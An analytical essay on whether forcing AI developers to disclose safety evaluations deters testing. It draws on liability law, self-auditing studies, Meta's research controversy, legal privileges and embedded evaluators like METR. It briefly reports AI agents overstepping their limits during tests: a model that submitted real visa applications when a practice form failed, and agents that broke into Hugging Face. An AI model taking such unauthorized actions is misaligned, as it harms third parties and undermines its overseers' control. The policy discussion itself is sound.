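A company may also be liable for failing to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held that manufacturers must test their products and know what an expert in the field would know. Deliberate ignorance is riskier still. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A written instruction to skip a test for fear of the result could hurt a developer about as much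 as a failed test. But someone who sues over a missing test normally has to show that it would have found the fault and prevented the injury, which is hard to do years later. Not knowing about a fault is therefore often less risky for the company than knowing about it.

Even if developers drop some tests, overall safety may not suffer. A test protects nobody if the company ignores the faults it finds, and managers have a reason to act if they know an investigator may read the results. A regulator that reads one company's results can also warn the others. Whether these benefits make up for the lost tests depends on how many tests companies drop, and which ones.

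### An invented test

Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million test with a 20% chance of finding a fault. Repairing the fault would save the company $50 million in refunds, emergency work and lawsuits, so the expected saving from the test is $10 million.

Suppose a test costs a company $2 million, has a 20% chance of finding a fault, and has an expected gain of $10 million before counting any liability from disclosure. If the test finds the fault, there is a 50% chance that the company will have to disclose the result, which would add $100 million in liability. The expected added liability is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million. Adding the $2 million test brings the expected cost to $12 million, which is more than the expected gain, so the company skips the test.

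A legislature could change that decision by penalising companies that don't test or by limiting how others may use the results. The table shows an expected penalty of $5 million (for instance, a one-in-four chance of a $20 million fine) and, separately, a use limit that cuts the added liability from $100 million to $30 million.

| In millions of dollars | No change | Penalty for not testing | Use limit |
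|---|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from the repair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the test | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected added liability | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Result if the company tests | −2 | −2 | +5 |
| Result if it doesn't | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Decision | Skip | Test | Test |

In general, the company tests if q(S − dL) + P > c. Here q is the chance of finding a fault, S is the saving from repairing it, d is the chance of disclosure, L is the added liability, P is the expected penalty for not testing, and c is the cost of the test. In the original case, S and dL are both $50 million, so they cancel out, and the company would lose $2 million on the test even if it were 90% sure that the model had a fault. A developer that is worried enough about disclosure may therefore avoid the tests it most expects its model to fail.

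The formula also shows how large a remedy has to be. An expected penalty above $2 million is enough, as is a use limit that brings the added liability below $80 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small by itself, even if skipping this test broke SB 53 and the company was certain to pay. The European Commission's maximum fine for a provider is at least €15 million, so a one-in-five chance of the full fine would probably be enough.

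The model assumes that disclosure costs the company the same amount whether or not it repairs the fault. But a company that repairs the fault before anyone uses the AI system would face little liability. A figure like $100 million is more plausible if the system is already on sale, or if the company found the fault and released the system anyway. The example also counts only the company's gains and losses. Added liability is mostly a transfer from the company to other people, so society gains $8 million from the test, and more if the fault would have hurt people who never sued.

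Real companies also choose how thoroughly to test and how to word the report. The person making these choices may have different interests from the company's. A manager who wants to release a model by June may not care much about a lawsuit in 2030.

Economists worked out a more general version of this problem for pollution. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2000) assumes that when a firm investigates itself, its violations become easier to catch. The paper's example is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which reviewed its own operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

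Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm, and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding it if the firm has investigated and a 20% chance if it hasn't. If the fine is $20 million, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $10 million, so it will repair the leak whenever the repair costs less than the harm. But a firm that never investigated expects to pay only $4 million. Investigating therefore raises the firm's expected fine by $6 million if the leak turns out to be too expensive to fix. If the leak is worth fixing, finding and repairing it saves the firm only the $4 million it would have expected to pay, while society avoids $10 million of harm.

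Pfaff and Sanchirico propose larger fines for firms that didn't investigate. In the example, a $50 million fine for the firm that didn't investigate would make both firms expect to pay $10 million. The firm that investigated faces the full fine for harm it leaves in place, so it still has a reason to repair the leak. The regulator needs to know whether a firm investigated, and Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that it usually will. They suggest judging by how the regulator found the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm had taken steps to correct it. Finding out may be easier for an AI regulator, which can demand the computer logs that a large evaluation leaves.

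### Factories that audit themselves

American states have tried protecting companies' reviews of their own pollution since the 1990s. Some made the audit reports privileged, and some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported themselves. If fear of disclosure had deterred companies from auditing, they should have audited more once they were protected.

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states. Factories audited themselves at nearly the same rate whether their state had an audit law (78%), only a policy (82%) or neither (80%). Four years earlier the rates had been 74%, 76% and 73%, so auditing had grown slightly more in states that gave companies no protection. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) concludes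 that the laws had no effect on auditing. Stoner and Miller both worked for the Environmental Protection Agency, which opposed these laws and paid for the survey but didn't write the questions.

The survey is useful evidence but can't rule out a small effect. If the groups were about the same size, it would have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points. Only 41% of the factories contacted took part, and careful ones may have been more willing to answer. The survey also measured whether a factory did audits, but not how thorough they were.

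At about 90% of the factories that audited, managers said that measuring compliance and finding violations before an inspector did were very important reasons. Among factories that didn't audit, 57% in states with no protection and 47% in states with an audit law said a very important reason was that an agency might use the report against them. Stoner and Miller reply that the EPA had rarely used audits in this way. But a state law doesn't stop the federal government from demanding a report, so managers in states with an audit law still had some reason to worry. The survey may therefore show that weak protection doesn't encourage auditing, but be weaker evidence about strong protection.

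Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, also observed which companies audited themselves. They studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and owned by a sample of S&P 500 companies. Privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on auditing. Firms that inspectors had visited before were more likely to audit, and facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the Act. But privilege laws were associated with significantly worse compliance, perhaps because companies felt safer ignoring what they found.

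Other studies are more favorable to audit privilege laws. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, followed about 9,500 hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. She estimated that under the EPA's policy of reducing penalties for companies that report themselves, a typical facility had an 18% chance of a violation in a given year, or 15% if its state also had audit privilege. She suggests that privilege may have encouraged companies to audit and so prevent violations, but she had no data on which facilities audited.

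Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, object that many of the violations Stafford counted were paperwork errors, and that she counted facilities with one small violation the same as those with several serious ones. They measured toxic emissions instead, by industry and state, from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. They too attribute the reduction to extra auditing that they didn't observe.

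The two studies that looked at auditing directly found no clear effect from legal protection, and the two that found benefits had to infer the auditing. That counts against a large deterrent effect, but Hester (2022) considers the data too thin to show whether these privileges promote good behaviour or hinder regulators. Researchers also disagree on how much audits help. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, note that an earlier study of theirs found no significant long-term benefit among hazardous-waste producers in Michigan. Their later work on air pollution gave different results depending on whether they accounted for how companies divide decisions between headquarters and factories.

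The evidence is better that companies will disclose violations if the alternative is worse. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering lower penalties to those that audited themselves and warning that it would inspect the industry the next year. Twelve mills disclosed violations, according to Stoner and Miller. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. Regulators also scrutinized these firms less. But the firms had volunteered, so they may have already meant to improve.

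AI developers differ from factories in ways that could make compelled disclosure either less or more likely to discourage testing. Environmental audits check factories against detailed rules and often find clear violations, whereas a bad evaluation score usually doesn't mean that a developer has broken the law. AI developers should therefore be less afraid of their results. But factory owners expect inspectors to find leaks eventually, while few officials can examine an unreleased model, so if a developer doesn't look for a hidden fault, perhaps nobody will until the model causes harm.

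### Hospitals that admit mistakes

Hospitals have tested the assumption that disclosure makes liability worse. Since 2001 the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims against the health system before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. For every 100,000 patient encounters, new claims fell by 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month, and lawsuits fell by 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The monthly cost of liability fell by 59%.

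The size of the fall in claims is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 5% to a 56% reduction. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period, so disclosure may not explain the whole fall. The health system employed its own doctors and owned its insurer, which made it easier to settle quickly. The study still shows that a large organisation could admit its errors for years without its liability costs rising.

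The results were less encouraging in Pennsylvania, where a 2002 law, Act 13, requires hospitals to tell patients about serious harm. *Breaking the Silence*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia that reviews earlier research, reports that the number of claims per admission didn't change, but that claims involving disclosure settled for much more. This may partly be because hospitals disclosed the worst injuries, which cost more anyway.

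Many states also stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, which is a simple use limit. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises research that found malpractice payments were 13% lower, or about $32,000 less per payment, in states with such a law. A comparison between states can't prove that the laws caused the difference. Even if they did, a 13% reduction would only lower the added liability in the invented example from $100 million to $87 million, and the company would still skip the test.

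The Michigan results are hard to apply to AI. A hospital usually faces one injured patient, who already knows that something went wrong and may mainly want an explanation and fair payment. A developer that sends an evaluation to the FTC gives its users neither, and the same fault may have affected a million of them. The studies also counted claims and didn't measure whether doctors investigated more or fewer errors, though investigating errors is the closest thing a hospital has to internal testing.

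### Meta's research after the 2021 leak

The accounts of what happened at Meta are closer to what critics fear. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents showing that the company's own researchers had found that Instagram could harm teenage girls. According to claims that current and former employees made to Congress in 2025, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, politics and harassment six weeks after the leak (Silberling, 2025, *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*).

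*Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* reports that six researchers alleged Meta used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto safety research. In a letter that Senator Blackburn's office reproduced in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, senators who had seen the whistleblowers' documents wrote that a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. One of the researchers, Cayce Savage, told the Senate that Meta had reacted to Haugen's leak by "cracking down on research internally", according to Techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Managers told researchers that this was to protect them from being part of the next leak.

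These accounts describe several reactions. In written answers to senators, Savage (2025) said that Meta's lawyers never let her do research with children under 13, so those studies didn't happen. AllMind's *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, a summary of the news coverage, says Meta allegedly encouraged staff to report findings vaguely and avoid terms like "not compliant", which would leave the research in place but make the record less useful. SiliconANGLE's *Meta whistleblowers claim company buried information on child safety* (2025) reports that Jason Sattizahn, who studied Meta's virtual reality products, accused the company of erasing data it didn't like, which is worse than vague wording and sometimes a crime.

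According to AllMind, Meta denies any such pattern and says it approved numerous studies of young people's safety. Savage quotes Meta as saying that it used research to develop protections such as parental supervision and settings that limit whom teenagers can talk to. Savage replies that safety features for children reached Meta's virtual reality devices only in mid-2022, six years after the first headset went on sale. Both sides could be partly right. Meta might have approved many studies and still blocked the few most likely to produce embarrassing answers, so the number of studies wouldn't settle the argument.

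If the whistleblowers' accounts are accurate, the Meta case is good evidence that a company may restrict research after outsiders read it. It is weaker evidence of how companies respond to regulators' demands. Haugen's documents went to the press as well as to officials, and Meta had no chance to object or negotiate terms. A confidential demand might alarm a company much less. Leaks may also make a company more resistant to change. In a letter to Meta, Republican senator Grassley (2026) quoted an executive who told staff that people expect a leak to pressure the company to change, but "the opposite is more likely".

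The trials of 2026 gave companies a more direct reason to worry. In March a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta, and the next day the Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google. In *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, Carter (2026) doubts that the verdicts will survive appeal. But the same evidence can come up in many trials, and Lexi Hazam, a lawyer for plaintiffs in similar cases, said the verdicts had shown "how credible to juries it is" (Bloomberg, *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*). An added liability of $100 million from one set of internal studies is therefore plausible.

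Meta's public image was also part of the problem. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the internal findings seemed to contradict the way the company portrayed itself in public, according to *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026). The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* likewise describes plaintiffs comparing the research with Meta's image as a safety-conscious company. A company can narrow that gap by making more modest public claims, without cancelling any research. Boland doesn't seem to think Meta did this. Tech Defused reports his view that Meta's researchers have lost the relative freedom they once had.

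### What AI developers have done so far

Vanian warns that AI companies could draw the same lesson from the verdicts. The events of 2026 provide some mixed evidence of how these companies behave under pressure.

Anthropic kept disclosing failures while the government was investigating it. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously revealed. In October Anthropic told the government that a model had submitted real visa applications. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real one, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Later that month Anthropic's share prospectus described more failures.

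This is evidence against the strongest form of the deterrence argument, but one company's behaviour can't prove much. The State Department already had the applications on its computers and might have traced them, and securities law required Anthropic to describe its risks to investors. Also, a company that has decided to hide something doesn't appear in the record.

Within days, Anthropic faced the White House's reporting instruction and the FTC's demands, which could discourage a more cautious developer. A rival might conclude that candour brings trouble, or equally that Anthropic would have been in far more trouble if officials had found the applications first.

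These incidents also show that testing can create liability without any disclosure. Anthropic's visa applications and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face both happened during tests. If developers now run fewer tests of what their agents can do on a computer, they may be afraid of another break-in rather than of the FTC, and a researcher who only counted tests would have trouble telling which.

The reporting laws may have had little effect on internal testing because they have forced companies to reveal so little. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that the agents had attacked, and the developers' own announcements. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, although OpenAI did notify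 the EU authorities. Companies have little reason to stop testing under a law that rarely compels a report, so we can't infer from their behaviour how they would react to a stricter one.

Changes in what developers publish are also hard to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. California didn't pass SB 53 until months later, so the law can't have been the reason. Competition can also lead developers to cut tests to save time, even when they have no legal reason to do so.

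A better measure would be the number and difficulty of the tests developers ran before each release, and the hours they spent on them. Researchers could compare developers just above SB 53's revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after the law took effect. The comparison would be rough, because few companies are near the threshold and the models keep changing, but it would be more informative than counting published reports.

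### Testing the next model

If the developer in the example demand hands over its release evaluation, item (d), it will almost certainly still run one for its next model, because its managers can't decide whether to release it without one. The staff may write the evaluation more carefully, which isn't always bad. "The model gave working instructions in 31 of 200 attempts" is more useful to an engineer than "this thing is terrifying", and less likely to mislead a jury.

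Optional tests are more at risk. For example, a researcher might want to spend two months studying whether the model encourages delusions in people who talk to it every day. No law requires this study, the company has no simple fix if the answer is yes, and millions of people already use the older model, so the saving S is small and the added liability L is large. A developer worried about lawsuits would probably cut this study first, even though outsiders would find it very hard to do themselves.

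An authority could watch for this by requesting the test plans for both models and comparing them. If a test had disappeared, the authority could ask the head of safety who cancelled it and why. There might be a good reason, such as a newer test that covers the same danger. But if the company cancelled the original test on its lawyers' advice, the reason would probably stay privileged.

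## Legal protections for companies that examine themselves

A developer can ask a judge to keep potentially damaging test results from an opposing party, even if no lawyer was involved in the tests. It would rely on the self-critical analysis privilege, a proposed protection for an organisation's candid reviews of its own failings. US courts seldom accept this privilege. Legislatures and agencies have been more willing to protect self-examination. Hospitals, airlines, banks and factories all have some protection when they report their own mistakes, but AI developers have very little.

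### A hospital's minutes

The self-critical analysis privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The plaintiff in a malpractice suit over Frank Bredice's death wanted the minutes of any hospital committee that had discussed it. The hospital's doctors were expected by its accreditation body to meet at least monthly to review deaths, infections and mistaken diagnoses. Judge Corcoran thought they would stop speaking openly if one doctor's suggestion could be used in court as a denunciation of a colleague. He let the hospital withhold the minutes unless the plaintiff could show extraordinary circumstances.

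Corcoran's ruling protected the doctors' later discussion of the care, but not the care itself. The District of Columbia then wrote the rule into a statute, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (1989) later quoted. The statute does not cover primary health records, so a patient's family can still get the chart. Every state now has some law protecting medical peer review.

Some judges extended the idea to other organisations, such as employers reviewing their own hiring. They have generally set four conditions:

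- the organisation claiming the privilege carried out a critical review of itself;
- the public has a strong interest in the free flow of this kind of information;
- forced disclosure would reduce that flow;
- the organisation expected to keep the document confidential, and did.

### Three courts that refused

The most important case for a developer facing the FTC is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.* (1980). TRW, a credit-reporting company, expected an FTC complaint in 1972 and sent its own auditors to check whether its branches were obeying the law. The auditors described the problems they found and suggested solutions, and the branch managers replied in writing. When the FTC subpoenaed TRW four years later, the company produced more than 30,000 pages but withheld 167 of these reports and replies.

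The court ordered TRW to hand over the documents. It noted that courts had apparently always refused the privilege when a government agency wanted the documents, because the public has a strong interest in quick investigations. Congress had also given the FTC broad power to obtain documents, and the judges didn't think they could add an exception. They held that no such privilege protects documents from an otherwise valid FTC subpoena.

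The Supreme Court also refused to give universities special protection for confidential tenure reviews. After the University of Pennsylvania denied Rosalie Tung tenure, she complained of race and sex discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The EEOC subpoenaed her reviewers' confidential letters and the files of five male colleagues. The university argued that the agency should have to prove a special need for these records.

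In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for academic peer review. Congress had given the EEOC access to any relevant evidence without making an exception for peer review, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that balancing confidentiality against the need for evidence was mainly the legislature's job. He feared that employers would use a new privilege to delay investigations, and that publishers and law firms would soon ask for one too. He also doubted that disclosure would do much harm, because although some reviewers might become less candid, others might back up their opinions with specific examples.

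The case closest to product safety began in December 1988, when Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped on the deck and injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a piece of mooring equipment. The ship's safety committee had discussed the leak, but the company gave him only heavily redacted extracts from the committee's minutes, and he lost at trial.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit granted the plaintiff a new trial and held that the privilege for self-critical analysis doesn't cover routine safety reviews that a company chooses to carry out before an accident. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall wrote that companies have many other reasons to do these reviews, especially to avoid lawsuits and a bad reputation. Carmakers kept testing their cars even after Ford's own memo weighing costs against safety helped bring enormous punitive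 damages against it. She also doubted that companies usually mean to keep such reviews secret, since there is little point in collecting information about hazards and hiding it. She allowed that it may be unfair to use a self-assessment against a company that the government forced to write it, but American Hawaii Cruises had done its reviews voluntarily.

Hall also considered what Dowling would lose without the minutes, which could show whether the company knew about the leak, thought it dangerous, and told anyone to fix it.

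She was more open to protecting investigations carried out after an accident, because people are more likely to withhold criticism when there is already an injury to dispute. She didn't disagree with an earlier ruling that let a railway withhold the opinions and recommendations in its accident report.

### The release evaluation under *Dowling*

Item (d) of the example demand, the evaluation used to decide whether to release the model, is the kind of review that *Dowling* leaves unprotected. The developer ran it before anyone was hurt, as a normal part of preparing a product. Hall's point about incentives is strong here, because managers need the result. It is weaker for optional tests such as the study of chatbots and delusions, which wouldn't help sell the model.

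Her point about secrecy applies poorly to AI. A ship's crew should know about an oil leak, but a developer has good reason not to tell the public which prompts defeat its safeguards. Still, a court can protect that information by limiting who reads the report, without giving the developer a right to withhold it.

Whether the developer chose to run the test depends on the law. Where the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 applies, a developer could argue that the law compelled its self-criticism, so using it in a lawsuit would be unfair. If courts agreed, they would protect the tests developers have to run anyway and leave the optional ones unprotected, which is backwards if the aim is to encourage testing.

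A developer's best claim to protection would be for an investigation after an incident, such as OpenAI's review of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. A court might let the developer withhold its staff's opinions about what went wrong, but not the logs or the sequence of events. The claim would be useful mainly against private opponents, and would probably fail against the FTC because of *TRW*.

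### Protections in other industries

Legislatures can be more precise than judges about what they protect. The five schemes below differ a good deal.

| Scheme | Who receives the information | What it may not be used for | What stays discoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Patient safety organisations on a federal list | Evidence in civil, administrative and most criminal cases | Medical records and anything the hospital keeps for another purpose |
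| Voluntary aviation reporting | NASA, or a committee that includes the airline and its regulator | Punishing most unintentional violations | Flight records, witnesses' knowledge and sometimes the reports |
| Bank examination, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | Bank supervisors | Arguing that the bank waived its privilege by sharing | The bank's ordinary business records |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Federal agencies and other companies | Regulating the lawful activities of the company that shared it | The company's own records of the attack |
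| EPA audit policy | The EPA | Imposing most or all of the punitive part of a fine | The audit report and the records behind it |

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 comes closest to a full privilege. A hospital sends its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns across many hospitals. Neither a regulator nor an injured patient can normally subpoena the analysis, and sharing it as the Act allows doesn't end the protection. A judge may release it for a criminal case after reading it privately, but only if it contains important evidence of a crime and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

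A privilege for safety analysis gives hospitals a reason to label ordinary records as safety analysis. Southern Baptist, a Florida hospital group, put incident reports required by state law into its patient safety system and claimed the federal privilege for them. The Florida Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2017. State peer-review laws can be misused in the same way. In *Ervin v. Howard Univ* (2006), the court privately read a report with passages redacted as "peer review" and found that a fair amount of the redacted text was ordinary information from the hospital's daily work. Rhode Island tries to prevent this by statute. According to an opinion from the Rhode Island Judiciary, a record that is available from its original source doesn't become immune just because someone presented it to a review committee.

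The most useful idea from aviation is to separate the people who receive reports from those who impose penalties. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. Many airlines also run programmes in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews employees' reports.

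These programmes protect airlines less reliably in private lawsuits. A federal judge gave reports made under them a qualified privilege after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another judge refused to do so after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky.

Section 1828(x), which is much narrower, lets a bank show its lawyer's memo to a supervisor and still withhold it from shareholders who sue. But the supervisor can use everything in the memo against the bank. A separate privilege protects the supervisor's own opinions about the bank, but it belongs to the agency and doesn't cover facts.

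Under the 2015 cybersecurity law, a company that shares signs of an attack keeps any privilege and trade-secret protection and is protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself. The information it shares is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress temporarily revived it that November. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), written in June, warned that the protections would expire on 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, unless Congress acted. Information shared while the law was in force stays protected after a lapse, but new reports are not.

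The EPA's policy reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, but it doesn't make anything secret. A company avoids the whole punitive part of the fine if it finds the violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, usually within 60 days. It must also meet several other conditions. If it found the violation without a regular audit programme, the punitive part is reduced by 75%. The EPA can still take back the money the company saved by breaking the law. Neighbours who sue can ask for the audit report, although the EPA says it won't request such reports just to start an investigation.

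### Choices for AI

Congress could give AI evaluations a full privilege like the one for patient safety. This would remove most of the fear of disclosure, but it would also hide evidence that managers had ignored a warning. Such a privilege also suits AI less well than medicine. A hospital has a patient's chart as well as the committee's discussion of it, so the law can protect the discussion and leave the chart available. When a developer tests an unreleased model, the test is often the only record of how that model behaved, and a full privilege would keep that record from investigators. A sensible statute would leave the prompts, answers and scores available and protect at most the staff's comments on them.

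A use limit would let the authority read the whole evaluation. Congress adopted such a limit for plane crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of an accident, but nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers have to prove the cause with other evidence, such as testimony from their own experts and the investigators' factual records.

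A company could abuse a use limit by sending the authority its most damaging documents and then telling injured customers that they can't use them. The limit should therefore cover only what the company writes for the authority, not documents that already existed or the facts in them. The law also has to address evidence that plaintiffs find through an inadmissible report, for example by learning from it which engineer to question. If it barred that evidence too, judges would have to trace where each piece of evidence came from, as they do after a grant of immunity.

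Even a well-drafted limit on using a company's self-examinations as evidence may deprive someone with a genuine injury of the best proof of it. A limit that covered only the company's own comments would harm victims less, but it might not reduce liability enough to change which tests a company runs.

A no-waiver clause modelled on section 1828(x) would be much easier to justify. It would let the developer show item (c), the red-team report its lawyers commissioned, to the FTC without losing privilege against everyone else. Plaintiffs would be no worse off than if the developer had kept the report to itself, and the FTC would see more. The clause wouldn't protect item (d), which was never privileged.

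The main danger is that developers would put lawyers in charge of even more testing. A developer could also volunteer the reports that made it look careful and withhold the others. To prevent that, the clause could apply only if the developer handed over every privileged report on the same subject.

Congress would have to write the clause preserving privilege, since most federal appeals courts don't let a company and an agency preserve it by agreement. A state law would offer only partial protection. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so a California statute's protection might not apply in a federal securities case.

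Lower penalties for prompt reporting would work better for incidents than for evaluations, because an incident is something definite to report, while a bad score usually isn't a violation. Some companies would report only when they expected someone else to expose them. The EPA refuses leniency in that situation, and an AI regulator could do the same by checking when a journalist or a victim first contacted the company. A company might also hide one serious report among fifty trivial ones.

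Compulsory testing gives the developer no protection, but it prevents the developer from avoiding a bad result by not testing. It also requires someone outside the company to judge whether the tests were good enough, which leads to the last option, giving outside evaluators their own access. Evaluators can record failures that the developer would rather not write down, and can notice when the developer drops a test. How well this works depends on the terms, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluators, or can end their access, has some influence over what they say.

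Outside researchers can also test a model without a developer's invitation, although many companies' terms of service forbid it. A blog post from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Such promises would produce more evidence about released models, but they wouldn't protect the developer's own records or help anyone study a model before its release.

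The best combination is probably a no-waiver clause, a limit on how the staff's comments, but not the results, can be used, and compulsory tests with an outside check. The authority would get nearly everything, and injured people would still have the basic facts.

### What the current texts offer

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has neither a no-waiver clause nor a limit on later use. Its freedom-of-information exemption for verifiers' reports doesn't stop a plaintiff from asking the developer for its copy in discovery. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and verifiers' reports. The bill leaves states free to enforce their general consumer protection laws, so an official could read a developer's report and then sue the developer over the same events.

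The bill protects the verifier much better than the developer. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier therefore has a strong incentive to put faults in writing. The developer would then have 14 days to say in writing what it planned to do. These documents would be very useful both to a regulator and to anyone suing the developer.

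Because the bill lacks a no-waiver clause, a developer that gave the verifier its lawyers' red-team report would risk losing privilege over it, especially since officials could then ask for it. If the developer refused to share the report with the verifier, the verifier would have to disclose the gap, and a court might have to decide whether the bill overrides privilege. Copying the no-waiver sentence from the banking statute into the bill would resolve most of these problems.

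The sponsors were familiar with this kind of protection. DLA Piper reports that their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have extended the protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. The draft would also have protected employees from retaliation for reporting AI violations, but the July bill leaves that section out.

California's SB 53 has the same gaps. It neither states that a company keeps its privilege when it reports nor limits what the attorney general may use a report to prove.

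### Evaluators inside the companies

Without a statute, some developers have given outside evaluators access on terms they negotiated themselves, and those terms have changed quickly. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

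On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says that they can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

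In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

There are good technical reasons for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and outsiders cannot check those procedures by prompting the model.

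The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic holds the power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that some of them are too close to people at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, and the right to publish addresses part of the criticism, but not the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

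Redactions can also leave outsiders with a conclusion they can't check. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public couldn't have known how close the figure was to 2.

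A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in METR's report on AI research and development at Anthropic. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers to speed up. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. These reasons would not be enough to refuse an FTC civil investigative demand.

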